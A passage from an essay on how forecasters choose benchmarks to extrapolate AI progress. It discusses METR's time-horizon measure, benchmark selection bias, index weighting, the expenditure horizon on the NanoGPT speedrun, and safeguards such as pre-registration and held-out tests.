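The third criticism is about reliability. Ho argues that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, and extrapolates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve to estimate a 99% horizon of under a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to time accurately, and because a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar.

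The professionals METR hired succeeded at only about half of the one-hour tasks, so a 50% threshold is less lenient than it sounds. But their failures are weak evidence of how reliable an employee is. Ho points out that many of them lacked the right expertise or gave up out of boredom, and that the pay scheme rewarded guessing quickly and moving on to easier tasks.

### Selection that no forecaster intends

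Even a forecaster who uses every available benchmark has a biased sample of tasks. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because success has to be judged mechanically. Those tasks are also easier to train on. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Developers also have a reason to concentrate on well-known measures, and The Indian Express describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing to beat each other's time-horizon scores.

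Suppose there are ten kinds of work, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months in four of them and every year in the other six. If researchers have built benchmarks only for the four fast kinds, because those are easy to score, the median doubling time is four months across the benchmarks but a year across all ten kinds of work. Because every benchmark would show the same doubling time, a forecaster would be more confident in the wrong answer.

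Hard benchmarks attract attention because models fail them. AI therefore looks weak when one comes out and then seems to improve quickly, as with FrontierMath Tier 4. Researchers retire benchmarks once models master them, so the ones in use at any time make models look less capable than they are.

### Whether an index removes the choice

Combining many benchmarks into an index reduces the effect of a single faulty test or lucky run, and it keeps a forecaster from switching tests when the result is disappointing. But someone still has to decide which benchmarks to include and how much each one counts.

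Suppose task length doubles four times a year in coding and once a year in work that requires judgment. An index that averages the two rates with 80% of the weight on coding would grow by 3.4 doublings a year, compared with 2.5 if the weights were equal. AI would then reach month-long tasks, which are 3.8 doublings away, in 13 months according to the first index and 18 months according to the second. Adding several similar coding benchmarks to the ECI would have much the same effect as giving coding more weight.

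Results also depend on which models the index covers. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times on the company's own version of the index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed its higher estimate of 1.9 to the inclusion of unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed. Including unreleased models is better for judging progress inside the company, but outsiders cannot check those results.

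According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. It added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But METR also thought the index could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

Several forecasters moved their predictions earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thought they were right to do so but asked whether the forecasters were really that sensitive to the exact points on one graph, since AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

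### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct protection is to choose the measure, window and threshold before seeing the results. METR similarly chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then runs the model on a separate, larger set. This lets METR adapt the harness to each model without tuning it to the final score.

A measure chosen early can become unusable before the forecast ends. Someone who chose SWE-bench Verified in early 2025 would have needed a replacement about a year later, when OpenAI stopped reporting it. METR's January suite became unreliable above 16 hours. It helps to decide in advance what will count as saturation and what will replace the measure. Gaps in the data are harder to plan for. METR warns that it lacks the capacity for complete coverage, so its chart is not a full record of the most capable models.

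Reporting every reasonable result shows readers how much the forecast depends on the choice of measure. For tasks that take a working month, the dates range from October 2026 to December 2029, which is too wide for most decisions. This is also not a probability range, because there is no reason to treat the five rates as equally likely. Leaving out the two borrowed rates narrows the range to January 2027 to April 2028. That is another choice, but readers can see the reasons for it and disagree. Neither range covers kinds of work that nobody has measured.

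A forecaster can also test a method by predicting a benchmark that wasn't used to build it. Zhu's two tests check whether such a benchmark adds anything new. Fithian used cross-validation, fitting curves to part of the data and checking them on the rest, and found that a flexible curve predicted METR's results better than a straight line. He recommends reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots that show whether they are valid, especially as researchers add longer tasks. In all such tests, the held-out tasks usually resemble the others, so success in predicting one coding benchmark from another is no evidence about management or nursing.

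The remaining safeguard is to choose a measure that matches the question. To find out whether AI can speed up AI research, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it.

METR estimated expenditure horizons for six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300.

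This measure is much closer to the question than a time horizon on general software tasks, but it covers only one contest, in which the agents started from code that people had already optimised heavily. The figure for human cost rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. Measures that fit the question well are often too new to support a forecast, and this one does not yet have a long enough series of results for anyone to calculate a reliable growth rate.

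### The case for one well-understood measure

The more measures forecasters can choose from, the easier it is to pick one that suits their argument. Someone who has used METR's 50% horizon since 2025, through fast and slow periods, has less freedom to do this than someone who chooses from 40 benchmarks for each forecast. METR's measure also tracks progress over a long period on a common scale, which most benchmarks don't.

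The faults of METR's time-horizon measure are unusually well known, largely because METR publishes its data and code. Outsiders have tested the human completion times, the shape of the curve and the effect of task difficulty. A newer or more realistic measure may have equally large errors that nobody has looked for. Ho criticizes how people interpret the chart, but thinks METR found real exponential growth on the kinds of tasks that software benchmarks capture, and gives more weight to the doubling time than to the horizon itself.

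A forecaster can correct for a biased measure if the bias is constant. If horizons on a company's real work were always 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, they would be five doublings behind, and at 131 days per doubling, every forecast date would be about 22 months later. This correction fails if the gap is growing. Forecasting real work from METR's curve therefore requires repeated measurements of the gap. So far, these cover only a few months and come from companies reporting on their own models.
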